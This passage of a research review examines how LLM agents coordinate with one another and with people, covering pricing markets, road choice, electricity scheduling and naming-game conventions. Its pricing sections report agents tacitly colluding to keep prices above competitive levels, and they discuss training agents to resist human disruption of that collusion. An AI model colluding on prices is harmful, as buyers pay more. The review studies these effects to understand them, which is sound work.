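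Both models could see each other's prices and had instructions to value future profit, so each had a reason to cooperate and could detect if the other stopped. They only needed to settle on a price, and this was easier because one seller changed its price less than the other, which made that price a reference point. The description of one model as leader and the other as follower relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what drove their choices.

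A person could also take the follower's role, as most of Zhou's students eventually did with their algorithm, and would then disrupt coordination no more than the smaller model did.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the patience and data tests with GPT-5-mini, running each combination five times. Differences between the agents again lowered prices, but from a much higher starting point. The average price was 2.31 with two patient agents, 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted, and 2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. The two lower averages are still above the monopoly price of 1.92, so a difference between agents can weaken coordination without giving buyers a competitive price.

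A third copy of the same agent raised the average price, while a fourth and a fifth lowered it. The table understates how far these prices were above the competitive level, because its percentages for three, four and five sellers use the competitive price for two. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The agents' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. Three agents charged the monopoly price for a three-seller market. With five agents, prices never settled but stayed clearly above the competitive level.

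### Models from different companies

Sellers who buy pricing tools from different companies might coordinate less well than sellers who all use the same one. Lee tested this by mixing the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in four-seller markets. In some markets, two sellers used one provider's model and two used another's. In others, each seller used a different provider's model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

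Overall, mixing made no clear difference. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 40% for unmixed ones (p = 0.38). The results for particular combinations varied much more:

| Models in the market | Extra monopoly profit captured | Average of the same models' unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
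| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

Lee explains the pattern mainly by where prices started and when they stopped moving. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them. Prices usually stopped at a higher level in markets with two Gemini sellers, while DeepSeek pushed Claude's price further down before Claude stopped responding.

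The market with one of each model came closest to competition, with an average price of 1.41 compared with a competitive price of 1.33, but three of its 20 runs ended near monopoly profits. The evidence for the two-model combinations is weaker, because none of those effects remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. All the models were small, with their reasoning turned down as far as possible, and larger models may behave differently.

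Price stability depended mostly on whether GPT was among the sellers, as it adjusted its price throughout. Only 11 of the 100 markets with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Prices could still be high without settling. Markets with two GPT and two Gemini sellers averaged 2.06, about the monopoly price.

These results suggest that a person who changed prices constantly could keep such a market from settling, as the GPT sellers did, while a person who stayed just below the other sellers might only earn more. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85, and DeepSeek made substantially more profit. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 22% of the time. A person facing such agents could take some of their sales without starting a price war or bringing the high price down.

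Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who compared pairs of sellers using models from the same provider with pairs using models from different providers. Both kinds of pairs colluded about as much. A different company's model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent person, at least in a two-seller market.

### Training agents for human partners

If agents disrupt each other because they haven't learned to work together, training with people might remove some of the disruption that people cause. Researchers have studied this most in games where all players share a goal. No player in such a game can gain by undercutting a partner, so a failure to coordinate is more likely to come from misunderstanding.

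Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The cooks share a small kitchen, so they must divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

Some agents trained in self-play. To train another agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings into two sets. They used one set to build a program that imitated human moves, and trained the agent with that program. They used the other to build a second such program, which stood in for people in tests.

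The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with an imitation of human play did better. Another agent, trained directly with the stand-in, scored much higher with it than the self-play agents did, so clumsy human play could not explain the whole gap. Training with a varied group of AI agents didn't solve the problem either.

Next, 60 people each played with one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with human data scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because people adapted to their partners. In one kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking in a particular direction. If a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person moved.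 In another kitchen, self-play agents waited at one pot while the person was filling a different one.

Later researchers have tried to prepare agents for a wider range of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that the imitation programs did not reproduce the full variety of human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that generates many different training partners and can use a small amount of human data to make them more realistic.

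More recent agents also adapt during the game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that infers its partner's strategy and adjusts its own. In a study that collected data from 119 people, it scored higher than GAMMA and one other agent. The researchers limited all the agents to human speed, so faster movement doesn't explain the result. A later paper on the same agent, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), also tests it with a partner whose strategy changes halfway through a game.

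Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with a variety of partners is often not enough to prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones. Their method blocks some situations during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect play. They report strong results with both human partners and unfamiliar machines.

LLM agents may need less preparation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompting a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This significantly improved coordination in a game where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

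A developer could apply similar methods to pricing, for example by training an agent on records of how people respond to price cuts. The agent might learn when to forgive an undercut or how to make its response easier to understand. But we can't tell from the cooking games how well this would work on someone who profits from undercutting.

### Cooperation when interests conflict

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first compared 25 algorithms in games where players can gain at each other's expense. The most successful, S++, switches between ready-made strategies based on their estimated payoffs. It learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people, they cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with other people in these games either.

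Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version of S++ that could exchange simple messages about its plans. In the final study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of cooperation both between two people and between a person and S#. With messages, S# cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other.

Two copies of S# still did better than any pair with a person in it. Even without messages, the two copies cooperated as often as the other pairs did with messages. A follow-up article, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it can't talk to them.

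Part of that gap arose because many people stopped cooperating after cooperation had been established, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizeable number broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of them would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# did. Training the algorithm to understand people better would not by itself change those habits.

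*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested a much newer partner, a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Its 234 participants played repeated games of prisoner's dilemma, some with the chatbot and some with another person. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round. If defecting once ends cooperation, cooperating is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 35%.

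Without conversation, people cooperated with the chatbot in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round added almost nothing. The chatbot began by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

A conversation between competing sellers about keeping prices high would be an explicit agreement, so the result without conversation is more relevant to tacit collusion. That result suggests that people may continue to disrupt cooperation even with an AI agent that is willing to cooperate from the start. They may disrupt it less if the agent can legally signal its intentions, such as by announcing that it will match any price cut.

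### How much is due to lack of preparation?

For algorithms that trained with one partner and then stopped learning, lack of preparation for other partners can explain the entire breakdown in coordination. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that an unfamiliar copy of the same algorithm was enough to cause it. This is the kind of disruption that better training is most likely to remove, and people wouldn't have to behave differently.

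It explains less of what happened in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, where the algorithm already had a response to every combination of prices. Many manual sellers still undercut it, at a cost to themselves. An algorithm that recognised the pattern could have protected its profit by keeping its price low for longer, but that would not have restored the high price.

Preparing agents for human rivals may work better when those people respond to their own earnings. Zhou's algorithm, designed for human rivals, eventually drew most of them into collusion. Collina and colleagues also show that agents can sustain high prices around a manual seller once they have information about how that person plays. Both results concern one person at a time, and an agent with such information about two or more people still can't make them cooperate with one another.

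Researchers could apply the method of Carroll and colleagues to pricing by training a program to imitate a human seller. They could then compare its effect on a market of colluding agents with the effects of a real person and an unfamiliar algorithm. If the imitation lowered prices as much as the person did, developers could train their agents against it, and the protection that people give buyers might not last.

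## Roads and electricity: people who take the option that similar agents avoid

AI agents choosing between roads can all end up worse off simply because they reason alike, whereas sellers can keep prices high because each expects the others to respond to an undercut. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested what happens when people share the roads with such agents. People increasingly took the road the agents avoided, which made the average journey much shorter. But once agents made up more than half of a group, people could no longer balance the traffic.

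### One warning and one crowded road

The game has two identical roads and $N$ commuters, who all choose a road at the same time each day. If $n$ of them take a road, the journey on it takes

$$t(n) = 20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. An even split gives everyone a journey of 60 minutes. If everyone takes the same road, the journey takes 100. When a share $p$ takes one road and the rest take the other, the average journey is

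$$T = p\,(20+80p) + (1-p)\,\bigl(20+80(1-p)\bigr) = 60 + 160\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The time lost therefore grows with the square of the imbalance, which is the distance between $p$ and one half.

In the main simulations, 50 agents played 60 rounds. Each was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off. An agent saw the rules, its own road and travel time on the previous five days, and a traffic broadcast. Its instructions also asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of each:

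| Broadcast | Median travel time (minutes) | Agents changing road each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 | 7% |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents then used the other road. Since the recommended road stayed nearly empty, the next day's broadcast recommended it again, with the same warning, and the agents avoided it again. Ezaki and colleagues continued these runs to round 100, and the pattern persisted in all ten groups.

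Without a broadcast, the agents wasted about as much time, but in a different way. In one run, they split 29 to 21 between the roads one day and 2 to 48 the next. After that, nearly all of them changed roads every morning, so the congestion moved from one road to the other each day.

### Similar choices without collusion

Collusion can't explain the crowded road, because every agent on it would gain by leaving and nobody would punish it for doing so. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a journey on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and would take 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less.

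The agents probably all make the same prediction. Each expects the others to follow the tip, so each avoids the recommended road, and the prediction is wrong because they all acted on it. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although such explanations may not show what drove their choices. Experience didn't correct the mistake. In groups of 20, the few agents that tried the emptier road and had a fast journey typically went back to the crowded road the next day.

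*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a simpler task. The study asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. In one version, participants did well only if their answer differed from a partner's. Two copies of the same model matched 27% of the time, two different models 9%, and two people about 4%. When the aim was to match, copies of a model succeeded 72% of the time and people 31%. Similarity therefore helps agents agree on a convention but hurts them when they need to choose differently, and it can also lead agents on a committee to cast identical votes.

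Agents can avoid matching if they differ enough from one another or choose at random. Ballestero and colleagues got models to match less often by having them list many answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped, but models still matched more often than people did. On the roads, a higher temperature barely changed the effect of the warning.

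Giving agents different information worked better. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues warned five agents and gave the other 15 yesterday's travel times. The median journey took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did. Agents with the travel times tended to crowd onto the emptier road, while those with the warning avoided it, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Variety can therefore come from differences in agents' information as well as from people.

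### What people did on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues first ran 12 groups of 20 people with no agents, for 40 rounds each. Participants earned a larger bonus if their own journeys were shorter. Their journeys averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

These people were not choosing at random, although a group in which everyone flipped a coin would also average 62 minutes. Some usually followed the broadcast and others usually did the opposite, and most kept the same tendency throughout the session. Overall, they chose the recommended road 51% of the time. With the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people.

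People don't always balance so well. In experiments by Chmura and Pitz, cited in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), people competing for limited capacity swung back and forth, often to extremes. In the paper's own tests, LLM agents coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20, each with 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents. Everyone received the tip and warning. Participants knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones. The table gives mean travel times in minutes, with the unmixed groups for comparison.

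| AI agents among 20 | People taking the road agents avoided | Whole group | Human seats | Agent seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 91% | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | – | About 96 | – | About 96 |

(In the first row, which has no agents, the percentage is for the recommended road.)

People shortened the average journey in two ways. First, their choices were more varied than those of the agents they replaced. If people had kept choosing as they did in all-human groups, a group with 15 agents would have averaged about 80 minutes instead of 96. Second, people adapted, which lowered that group's average further, to 71 minutes. In a group with ten agents, adaptation lowered the average from about 68 minutes to 62.

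With five agents on one road, traffic balances if ten of the 15 people (67%) take the other road, and 65% did. With ten or more agents, every person should take the other road. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of people took it in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% in rounds 31 to 40. At one journey per working day, 30 rounds would take six weeks.

People could adapt without understanding the agents. In the mixed groups, they changed roads 73% of the time after a slow journey but only 22% of the time after a fast one. They were poor judges of how many agents they faced, guessing 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. Like the manual seller in the theory of Collina and colleagues, they could disrupt the pattern just by moving towards whichever option had been working better.

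This habit worked because the agents in groups of 10 or 15 nearly always avoided the same road. It would probably fail if the agents all changed roads every morning, as they did without a broadcast. A person who had a slow journey would switch roads along with the crowd, and a person who had a fast one would stay put and meet the crowd the next day. People might eventually notice the pattern and do the opposite, but Ezaki and colleagues tested mixed groups only with the tip and warning.

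### How much people can compensate

Suppose all $K$ agents take the same road. If they make up no more than half of the group, enough people can join them to split the traffic evenly. If they make up more than half, that road is too crowded even when every person takes the other one. The imbalance is then at least $K/N - 1/2$, and the average travel time is at least

$$T_{\min} = 60 + 160\left(\frac{K}{N}-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

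If all 15 agents in a group of 20 commuters take the same road, as they did in 80% of rounds, the imbalance is at least 0.25 and the average journey takes at least $60 + 160 \times 0.0625 = 70$ minutes. The actual groups averaged 71.0 minutes, so people did almost as much as they could. If 19 agents take the same road, the imbalance is at least 0.45 and the average is at least $60 + 160 \times 0.2025 = 92.4$ minutes. The one remaining person can save the group hardly any time, even by making the best choice every day.

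These are the times if all the agents take one road and all the people take the other:

| AI share | Average journey (minutes) | Each person | Each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 61.6 | 52 | 68 |
| 75% | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| 90% | 85.6 | 28 | 92 |
| 95% | 92.4 | 24 | 96 |

On the road, the outcome depends on the AI share of commuters rather than the absolute number of people, because a driver who leaves the crowded road removes only one car from it. Fifty people among 1,000 commuters can improve the average no more than one person among 20 can. In the pricing theory, by contrast, five manual sellers could hold the price down however many AI agents they faced, because the seller with the lowest price served the whole market.

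The benefit of having people fades gradually as the agents' share of traffic rises above half. At 60%, the unavoidable loss is less than two minutes a journey, but at 90% it is almost 26. The first few people therefore make the most difference. In a group of 20 agents that all take one road, replacing one agent with a person who takes the other saves an average of 7.6 minutes. When only 11 agents are left, replacing one more saves only 0.4 minutes.

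### Who bears the cost

The average journey took 71 minutes, but people's journeys were much shorter than agents'. In the groups with 15 agents, people's journeys were 16.5 minutes shorter than they would have been in balanced traffic, while the agents' were about 20 minutes longer. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people but none of the agents averaged less than 60 minutes.

If these agents had been driving for clients, their similar choices would have lengthened the clients' trips and shortened those of people who drove themselves. The agents in the experiment had no clients, so it doesn't show how clients would react, but they would have a strong reason to drive themselves. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, a client whose agent takes 80 minutes could switch to driving and take 44. A person who started using an agent would go from 40 minutes to 84. If commuters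 could see these differences, the AI share should fall towards half, where both roads take equally long. A client who sees only the agent's travel time might never learn that the other road was faster.

In other conditions, people who don't delegate can end up worse off. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Ingolstadt with 40% autonomous vehicles, each of which learned by trial and error to shorten its own journey. The autonomous vehicles' travel times fell by 3.7%, while human drivers' travel times rose by 1.7%.

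Two features of the simulation may explain why it gives the opposite result. The autonomous vehicles learned separately, so they could develop different habits, whereas the GPT agents all used the same model. The simulated human drivers also stopped learning when the autonomous vehicles arrived, so they couldn't switch to roads that had become faster. People's advantage in the two-road game came largely from switching in this way.

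### Would other agents crowd the same road?

The warning affected other models less. Ezaki and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both avoided the recommended road more often after the warning. Neither locked onto one road, which the researchers defined as a large imbalance, little switching and at least ten rounds in a row with the same road more crowded. But their traffic was far from balanced. Journeys were already slow with the tip alone, and the warning raised the median from 86 minutes to 89 with Claude and from 79 to 83 with Gemini.

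Turning on the original model's reasoning mode cut the average journey under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, and no group locked onto one road. But a more capable model can still make this mistake. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five with the tip and no warning. Its journeys averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone and 90 with the warning. The reasons it gave suggest that it predicted the rush to the recommended road without being warned.

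The mixed groups included only the original model with reasoning off, so it is unclear how people would respond to the others. A group that combined several models might spread out better, since Ballestero and colleagues found that different models matched less often than copies of the same model did. Ezaki and colleagues did not test such a group.

The comparisons between groups have weaknesses too. The all-human and all-agent groups did not play at the same time as the mixed ones. The researchers told the agents, but not the people, to think about other drivers' reactions. They also filled the groups that needed the most people first, so participants in different groups may have differed in other ways.

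Imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with five in all eight sets of groups. That gives p = 0.004 if the sets are independent, but some shared recruitment sessions. Two tests that allow for this give p = 0.06 and p = 0.25, the lowest values they could produce with so few independent units. The formula for the minimum travel time follows from the rules of the game whenever the agents all take one road, so it doesn't depend on these tests.

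### Cheap hours on the electricity grid

Cheap electricity can attract too many users at once, just as an empty road can. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rural German network in which 30% of connections have an electric car and 30% have a heat pump. When a separate program for each device minimised its cost at the same prices, the devices crowded into the cheapest hours, and the load on the local transformer peaked at 253% of its capacity. When each car had its own fixed charging time, drawn at random around 6 pm, and the heat pumps followed demand, the peak was 78.5%.

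These devices run ordinary optimisation programs instead of language models, but they crowd together for a similar reason, since they have the same goal and the same information. The varied charging times resemble those of people who plug in their cars when it suits them. Such habits can prevent an overload even if nobody intends to.

However, people would find it harder to compensate for the devices than for agents on a road. A driver notices when a crowded road makes the journey longer, but a household in the simulation pays the same low price whether or not the transformer is overloaded, so it has no reason to charge at another hour. Households that charge out of habit reduce the number of devices in the rush, but they aren't responding to it.

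Prices that respond to demand can help spread out charging. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) simulated home batteries using German data. If half of households own a battery and prices are fixed, simultaneous charging raises the local peak by 83%. If charging pushes up the price in cheap hours, the batteries charge at different times and the peak falls to 6% below its level without batteries. None of the 18 earlier simulations that Hirth reviewed included this effect, so they probably overstate the problem. Hein and colleagues also used fixed prices, so their peak may be too high.

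Hirth's result assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how batteries will respond. The local peak could still rise if many batteries were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, because their charging would have little effect on the national price. Hirth also points out that when several hours are equally cheap, nothing makes households with identical batteries spread their charging evenly across those hours, and a slightly cheaper hour could attract them all. Retailers would then expect the rush and that hour would become expensive, so the batteries could jump between hours much as the GPT agents jumped between roads.

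### When disruption would be a loss

Sometimes agents coordinate by choosing different options, and people who disrupt that coordination make everyone worse off. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies agents that schedule household appliances. In its example, two households want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, high demand raises the price and each pays 500 dollars. If one waits, each pays 250 dollars for electricity, but the one that waits also bears 300 dollars' worth of inconvenience. Waiting lowers the total cost from 1,000 dollars to 800, but neither household wants to wait because its own cost would rise from 500 dollars to 550.

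Taking turns can solve this. Perera and colleagues simplify the choice so that each household has a cost of 1 when both use the preferred time. If only one moves, it has a cost of $1+p$ and the other has none, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. Two households that alternate therefore have an average cost of $(1+p)/2$ a day. With $p = 0.5$ that is 0.75, a saving of 25%. The household that moves first pays $1+p$ on every other day, starting immediately. With a discount factor of $\delta$, this is better than paying 1 every day if

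$$\frac{1+p}{1-\delta^2} < \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \delta.$$

Simulated learners often failed to find this arrangement even when it was worthwhile. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.51$, most ended up using the preferred time every day. When Perera and colleagues added a reward for cooperation that lowered costs for the agents themselves and others, the agents learned to take turns. The reward makes this a less pure case of machine coordination, although nobody told the agents when to run the appliances.

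The arrangement didn't require everyone to use such an agent. When only one of two groups of learners received the extra reward, both groups had lower costs than when neither did. At low discount factors, the group without the reward benefited more, because the other group was more often the first to move to the inconvenient time. People who adopted the agents would therefore let others free-ride, but would still be better off than if nobody had adopted them.

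No people took part, and the simulated non-adopters could learn to take turns. A household that always insisted on its preferred time would end the turn-taking. The agents copy what the other household did the day before, so from the second day both households would use the preferred time. Each would then have a daily cost of 1 instead of an average of 0.75. Partial adoption helps here only if the remaining people learn to alternate with the agents, as Zhou's students learned to keep output low with their algorithm.

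## How many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention among AI agents

One dissenter rarely changes a convention, though one stubborn household can end a turn-taking arrangement. But a convention can collapse if enough members hold out for the same alternative. The smallest share of committed dissenters needed is called the critical mass. In experiments with AI agents, it has ranged from zero to two thirds of the group.

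### The naming game

Researchers usually study conventions with the naming game. Two randomly paired members of a population each pick a word from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if the words match and lose if they differ. No word is better than any other, and nobody earns anything for agreement across the whole population.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had LLM agents play this game, usually in groups of 24 copies of one model with ten letters as the words. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each saw a record of its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With each of the four models tested, groups still settled on a single letter, as did groups of 200.

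The agents' reactions to success and failure largely explain this. When choosing between two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99% of the time after matching its first partner and switched 97% of the time after failing to match. A letter that is slightly more common produces more matches, so it keeps its users and gains others.

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents ended up on the letter M, although Q should have been equally likely to win. Agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often, so checking the first choices of single agents would not have revealed this collective bias. Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents handled mixed experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing both times, chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time.

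Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group held its convention. They started the group in full agreement on one letter and had some agents use the other letter in every meeting. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
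| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any dissenters. The comparison between models is rough because each figure comes from only three or ten runs and the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory. All four models are now old.

### Why a minority can be enough

A member that knew what everyone was doing would switch only if more than half of its partners used the new word. A minority can overturn the convention because members judge by a few recent meetings, and by chance most of those will sometimes be with dissenters. Each member that switches then exposes others to the new word.

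Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, modelled this process. Let $p$ be the share of committed members and $q$ the share of all members using the new word. Everyone who isn't committed uses whichever word they heard more often in their last $M$ meetings as the listener. If $F(q)$ is the chance that this is the new word, the population is in a steady state when

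$$q = p + (1-p)\,F(q), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p = \frac{q-F(q)}{1-F(q)}.$$

With a memory of three meetings, $F(q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$. As $q$ rises from 0 to one half, the fraction on the right climbs to 1/9 and then falls back to 0. If the committed share is below 1/9, there is a steady state in which most members keep the old word. Above this critical mass of about 11%, that steady state disappears and the new word spreads to everyone.

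A longer memory makes a convention harder to overturn, because dissenters are less likely to make up most of a longer record. The same calculation gives a critical mass of 17% for a memory of five meetings and 24.2% for a memory of 12, which matches the simulations of Centola and colleagues. In their simulations, a memory of 100 meetings raises the critical mass to about 40%. The LLM agents' results ranged from 0% to 67%, mostly with a memory of five, so they were not just following the majority of their recent partners.

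People came much closer to the model. Centola and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30, where pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face. Players earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), confederates working for the researchers waited until a group had agreed on a name, then all began entering the same alternative name at once.

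In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the convention held, and only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to overturn the convention.

Estimates of the critical mass from earlier models and observational studies ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't universal, because the threshold depends on how much people remember and whether they prefer one option. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the experiment locates the threshold only roughly.

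### Easy in one direction, impossible in the other

For AI agents, a single percentage can be badly misleading. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pairing of eight emotion words, in populations of four open-weight models. They calculated the figures using a mathematical model of very large populations, which they checked against simulations.

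In the DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For a second pair of words, the thresholds were much closer, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. For a third pair, the population abandoned the first word without any dissenters, and no committed group of any size could bring it back.

The number of dissenters needed to overturn a convention therefore depends on the alternative they propose. People who object to a convention among agents might fail with one alternative and succeed easily with another. They would have trouble predicting which alternatives would work, because the pattern differed between models and an update to the agents' model could change it.

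The critical mass of dissenters also depends on population size. In a small group, a few chance meetings can decide the outcome, so the critical mass varies from run to run. It may rise or fall as the group grows, but above a certain size it settles at a stable value. Size can also affect which convention the agents adopt initially. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify, create or override the preferences of individual agents, depending on the model and the size of the group. According to NERDS, a Copenhagen research group involved in the work, two populations of the same model doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes just because one is bigger.

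A population that resists changing from convention A to B can sometimes get there through an intermediate convention, C, with a smaller push at each step. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of these two-step routes needed less total commitment than the direct change. Having a third word available can also shift the threshold, even if nobody promotes it.

### People as the dissenters

The committed members in these AI experiments were programmed agents that used the same word in every meeting, however often it failed. Flint and colleagues leave open how the process would work in groups that include people. Nobody seems to have tested whether human dissenters can overturn an established convention among LLM agents.

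Dissenters would lose points by holding out. Suppose six people in a group of 24 use a new word and 18 agents use the old one, with the payoffs from Ashery's experiment. A dissenter would match a partner in only 5 of 23 meetings and lose about 17 points per meeting on average. If that person gave in while the other five held out, they would match in 18 of 23 meetings and gain about 67 points on average. Even if the group adopted the new word, matching on it would earn no more than matching on the old one had. By contrast, a manual seller who undercuts, or a driver who takes the empty road, gains immediately from disrupting the machines. Dissenters from a convention need some other reason, such as the harm it does to them or to outsiders.

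A person who conforms adds nothing to the critical mass, and one who wavers adds less than a committed agent would. If the dissenters in Centola's model give in at random in one meeting out of four, the critical mass with a memory of 12 rises from 24% to about 34%. *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation* (Niu, Doyle and colleagues, 2017) also found that the critical mass changes when committed members can lose or regain their commitment.

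To form a committed minority, people who dislike a convention would also have to agree on an alternative. Centola's confederates were given theirs. If 30% of a population rejects the agents' word but splits evenly among three replacements, each replacement has only 10% behind it.

Counting the people is also not enough if they act more slowly than agents. Suppose people make up a quarter of a population, but each agent takes part in nine times as many meetings as each person. If partners meet in proportion to how active they are, people account for only 25 of every 700 partners, or about 3.6%. An agent that remembers only its last few meetings might not remember any with a person.

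A few people in well-connected positions could have more influence. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using response probabilities taken from four LLMs. In networks where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median critical mass was 3% when dissenters held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. A person whom hundreds of agents consult might therefore matter more than many people who each deal with only a few agents, but only if that person can keep up with the agents' requests.

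Agents may also follow a majority when they have nothing to gain from agreeing. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and others in which each agent saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again, with no reward for agreement. Most models tended to adopt the more popular option. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents stopped reaching agreement above about 30 members, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached it with 1,000. Dissenters facing a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have to overcome the tendency to follow the majority as well as the agents' memories.

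### People and LLM agents in one group

People can also make it harder for a convention to form in the first place. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had partners describe abstract figures for each other to pick out of a grid of ten. Over 50 turns, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% in pairs of people and from 56% to 99% in pairs of GPT-5 agents. In mixed pairs, it rose from 54% to only about 70%.

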